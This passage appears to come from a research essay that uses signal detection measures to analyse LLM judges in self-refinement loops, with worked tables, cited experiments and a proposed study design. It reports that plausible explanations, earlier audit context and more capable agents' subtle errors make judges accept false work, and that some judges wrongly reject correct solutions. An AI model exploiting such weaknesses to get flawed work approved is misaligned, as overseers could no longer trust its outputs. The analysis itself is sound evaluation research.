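d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −[z(TPR) + z(FPR)] / 2

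The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average scores of true and false claims. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages, so a positive c means a strict judge and a negative c a lenient one.

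The earlier judge that scored true claims at 8 on average and false ones at 6, with a standard deviation of 1, has a d′ of 2. Its threshold of 8 gives a c of 1. Adding a point to every score lowered c to 0 and left d′ unchanged, so the rise in the FDR came entirely from the drop in c.

Weaker discrimination can raise the FDR by just as much. The table starts with a judge that accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and shows two ways its FDR can rise to 30% when half of the claims are true.

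| | Before | Lower threshold | Weaker discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 80% | 92% | 70% |
| False claims accepted | 20% | 39% | 30% |
| FDR | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.05 |
| c | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |

The response criterion, c, should fall if models overrate their own revisions and rise if critique makes them reject more often. If models repeat their errors, both c and sensitivity, d′, should stay unchanged. On the conditional view, accurate feedback should raise d′ and inaccurate feedback should lower it.

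Looping until the critic approves can raise both the measured d′ and the FDR without changing the judge. If this judge gets five independent rounds and one approval is enough, its final decisions have a d′ of 2.97 and a c of −1.93, and the FDR doubles to 40%. In any single round, d′ is still 1.68 and c is still 0. Researchers therefore need to record the verdict from every round, because the final decisions depend on both the judge's behaviour and the stopping rule.

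### What the published rates imply

Both measures follow from the rates that Huang and colleagues published for the POPPER baselines.

| Hypotheses | Method | d′ (calculated) | c (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TargetVal-IL2 | CodeGen | 0.97 | 1.57 |
| | Self-Refine | 0.38 | 1.09 |
| TargetVal-IFNG | CodeGen | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| | Self-Refine | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| DiscoveryBench | CodeGen | 0.75 | 0.68 |
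| | Self-Refine | 1.13 | 0.63 |

By the reported figures, the critic weakened discrimination on both TargetVal sets and improved it on DiscoveryBench. But the d′ of 0 for TargetVal-IFNG comes from the TPR that is probably a copying error. Replacing that TPR with the one from TargetVal-IL2 would give a d′ of about 0.6.

The counts are also too small to support firm conclusions. If CodeGen had accepted one more false hypothesis per run on TargetVal-IL2, its d′ would have been 0.67 instead of 0.97. Even if every verdict were independent and Self-Refine ran three times, the fall of 0.60 in d′ would have a standard error of about 0.34. The evidence for a lower threshold is somewhat better, since c fell by 0.47 with a standard error of about 0.17. But the fall in c may only reflect repaired code, because a program that crashes gives the same results as a very strict judge.

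The GPT-4 verifier that Valmeekam and colleagues tested on Blocksworld in 2023 has a calculated d′ of about 1.1 and a very lenient c of about −1.6, based only on the final plans. If GPT-4 approved about 13% of all the invalid plans it saw, as estimated earlier, d′ would be nearer 3.2 and c about −0.5, so the stopping rule alone could make a fairly good verifier look poor.

The harsh prompt in *SoundnessBench* is a clearer case of a change in strictness without a refinement loop. It mainly raised Claude Opus 4.6's threshold, moving c from −1.24 to 0.08. It did not improve discrimination, as d′ fell from 1.33 to 1.01.

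All these calculations assume that the scores of true and false claims have the same spread. If they don't, moving the threshold can change the calculated d′ even though the scores stay the same. Suppose false claims average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and true claims average 8 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A threshold of 8 gives a d′ of 2, but a threshold of 6.5 gives 1.5. Checking the assumption requires graded scores or rates at several thresholds, because one pair of rates can't reveal the spreads. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted a model with unequal spreads to 168,000 trials from three language models. Raising the temperature changed both discrimination and the threshold, so adjusting even a simple setting may affect both.

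### What moves a judge's threshold

Experiments that hold the answer fixed suggest that the surrounding text mostly affects the threshold. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) reports the experiment closest to refinement. Three open models checked step-by-step mathematics solutions that people had labelled correct or faulty. In one condition, the prompt also contained an earlier exchange in which the same model had checked and repaired a solution to a different problem.

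The earlier exchange made the models more lenient in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and 13 of these shifts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ did. That isn't proof that d′ stayed the same, because the standard error for a change in d′ was twice as large as for a change in c. (The formula for c halves the sum, so this is true whenever the two rates come from independent samples.)

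But the FDR hardly changed. With equal numbers of correct and faulty solutions, the FDR calculated from the published rates for the main wording stayed at about 10% for one model and rose from 11.4% to 12.5% and from 9.1% to 10.3% for the other two. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct and faulty solutions judged correctly, rose in all 15 combinations. Leniency raised it because these models had been rejecting many correct solutions. The experiment excluded two models that didn't respond to changes in wording, and one of them became slightly stricter after the earlier exchange.

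Explanations can have a larger effect. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question and a fixed answer, with or without a plausible explanation for the answer. Explanations lowered c by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, with no clear change in d′. An ordinary justification raised the average FPR from 57.6% to 70.3% and the TPR from 76.7% to 87.4%. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, those averages imply that the FDR rose only from 43% to 45%. The judges already accepted so many wrong answers that further leniency couldn't raise the FDR much.

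This matters for refinement because revising a claim usually adds arguments for it. But more argument doesn't always make a judge lenient. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations alongside a description of the checks that supposedly supported them. As the description grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the models rejected rose from 39% to 60%. They still caught nearly every error, and d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7.

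One likely reason for the difference is that the restaurant reviews were in the prompt, so the model could compare each claimed check with the evidence. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the models said they could not tell which restaurant a review described. That complaint disappeared once the reviews had labels, though the models still rejected more correct recommendations as the descriptions grew longer. Refinement may therefore lower or raise the threshold depending on whether the judge can check the added arguments.

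### Judging again or judging something new

If judging again causes the harm, the harm should appear even when the claim stays the same. If rewriting causes it, the base rate of true claims should fall or the judge's error rates should be higher on the rewritten claims.

Rewriting can raise or lower the base rate. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, the share of right answers that revision made wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers it corrected, under all three methods of self-checking. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that self-correction raised accuracy from 71.6% to 73.9% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, even though the model was poor at detecting its own errors (d′ = 0.70).

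The judge's error rates can also change because better writers make more convincing mistakes. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge software patches by 35 coding agents and compared their verdicts with the results of software tests. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than the other half's. The judges also became worse at separating successes from failures as the agents improved. If revision similarly leaves only the subtle errors, f will rise on the rewritten claims.

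That comparison was between agents rather than drafts, so it only suggests what revision might do. The tests are also imperfect. Another model, which saw the official fix but not the test results, disagreed with the tests on 23% of a sample of failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. These disagreements weren't more common for the stronger agents, so they probably don't explain the pattern.

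### Whether errors repeat, and whether stronger models make fewer

Looping until approval does the most damage when a judge's verdicts on the same work vary. Li had the judges assess the same patches again much later, and 88% to 92% of the verdicts stayed the same. If the overall acceptance rate didn't change, the published agreement statistics imply that a rejected patch had roughly a 12% to 23% chance of being accepted the second time, depending on the judge. Errors mostly repeat, but verdicts vary enough for a long loop to matter. The calculation mixes good and bad patches, so it doesn't show how often a *false* claim gets through on a later look, which is the rate that determines the FDR.

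Some evidence suggests that stronger judges have steadier thresholds. In the restaurant experiment, the most detailed description raised wrongful rejections from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-next-80B, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two versions of Claude Opus. In Cai and colleagues' tests, explanations cut the rejection of wrong answers by about 20 points among the open models. Four of the six proprietary models rejected 4 to 13 points fewer wrong answers, and the other two rejected more. The models also differ in developer and training, so it's hard to say what made some of them steadier.

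When Mazaheri and Mazaheri let two models reason before answering, wrongful rejections fell from 18.5% to 6.3% in one and from 23.2% to 5.9% in the other. An earlier audit still reduced the remaining wrongful rejections by nearly a fifth. In most refinement loops the same model writes and judges, so a stronger model judges better but also makes mistakes that are harder to find. Which of these effects matters more is an open question.

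### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would use claims already known to be true or false. One model would judge each claim once, then again without criticism, again after criticising its reasons, and again after rewriting the claim to answer the criticism. Separately, a fresh judge that hasn't seen the earlier rounds would judge the rewritten claims. It should also judge the original claims, since it may be stricter or more lenient than the first judge. Using both a new call to the same model and a different model as fresh judges would help separate the influence of earlier rounds from a model's preference for its own text.

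Every arm needs the same amount of computation. If an arm has fewer steps, researchers can use its remaining calls for extra independent verdicts and report the majority vote next to the first verdict. The loops should run for a fixed number of rounds, even after an approval. Researchers can then apply different stopping rules to the same record and see how much of the rise in the false discovery rate each rule causes.

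Testing the conditional view requires one more arm, in which the model gets accurate feedback instead of its own criticism. True claims must get feedback too, or else receiving feedback would reveal that a claim is false.

| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Models overrate their own revisions | c falls when the author judges its rewritten claims, and falls less for a fresh judge |
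| A second look adds little evidence | Most verdicts repeat, and t and f barely change even if confidence rises |
| Looping until approval admits false claims | The FDR rises if one approval is enough, but not if only the last verdict counts |
| Critique makes models reject | c rises after criticism of an unchanged claim |
| Refinement depends on the feedback | d′ or the base rate rises with accurate feedback and falls with poor feedback |

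More than one of these results could occur together. For instance, c might rise after criticism and then fall after rewriting.

People who don't know which arm a claim came from should label every rewritten claim as true, false or too vague to test, and note whether it still answers the original question. Vague claims need their own count, so that hedging can't lower a model's FDR.

The experiment should report the FDR at several base rates, such as 10%, 30% and 50% true claims. If each claim has its own prompt, the mix of claims can't affect the judgements, so researchers can run the experiment once and reweight the results for claims that began as true and claims that began as false. The prompt shouldn't state a base rate, because Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that most models with post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, reacted to a stated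 base rate more strongly than probability theory warrants.

The results should also include abstentions, counted separately for true and false claims. Otherwise, a judge that only switched from rejecting claims to answering "uncertain" could appear to have changed its threshold for acceptance.

### How many claims the experiment needs

Suppose refinement raises the FDR from 20% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, with independent arms, the number of *accepted* claims needed in each arm is about

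n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

where 1.96 is z(0.975) and 0.84 is z(0.8). A smaller rise, from 20% to 25%, would need about 1,090.

The number of claims to judge is larger, about 580 per arm for a judge that accepts half of them. CodeGen accepted only about 4 of 70 hypotheses per run on TargetVal-IL2, so at that rate it would need more than 5,000 per arm. Rerunning the same 70 hypotheses wouldn't solve this, because repeated verdicts on one hypothesis aren't independent evidence.

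With 290 true and 290 false claims in each arm, and a judge that starts with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the smallest change the experiment could detect is about 0.24 in c and about 0.47 in d′. Judging the same claims in every arm would usually make smaller changes detectable, provided the analysis compares the verdicts on each claim across arms. The improvement depends on how closely those verdicts agree, so a small pilot would be needed to estimate it.

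### Correcting for the judge's errors

Labelling thousands of claims is expensive, so researchers may want to estimate the FDR from the judge's verdicts and a smaller labelled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If A is the share of claims that the judge accepts, the estimated base rate is

b̂ = (A − f) / (t − f)

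and the estimated FDR is (1 − b̂)f / A. For example, if a judge with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 accepts 38% of a new set of claims, about 30% of them are true and the FDR is about 37%.

This works only if t and f are the same for the new claims as for the labelled sample, and refinement may well change them. Suppose half of the claims are true before and after revision, but the revised false claims are more persuasive, so f rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The judge now accepts 55% of the claims, and its real FDR has risen from 20% to 27%. Someone who applied the old error rates would attribute the extra acceptances to a larger share of true claims, and would estimate that 58% of the claims were true and that the FDR had fallen to 15%.

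Li found the same problem when software agents changed but the judge stayed fixed. Across 20 pairs of agent versions and three judges, the raw verdicts misstated the difference between two versions by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old version increased the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The formula divides any change in the judge's behaviour by t − f, and the median t − f for these judges was only 0.19 to 0.38.

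Li recommends labelling a sample of the current outputs from both versions on the same tasks. For refinement, that means labelling the same claims before and after revision. Software can combine those labels with the judge's verdicts on the remaining claims. In Li's experiment with 80 labelled tasks, adding the verdicts narrowed the average 95% interval for the difference between two versions only from 14.9 to 14.2 percentage points.
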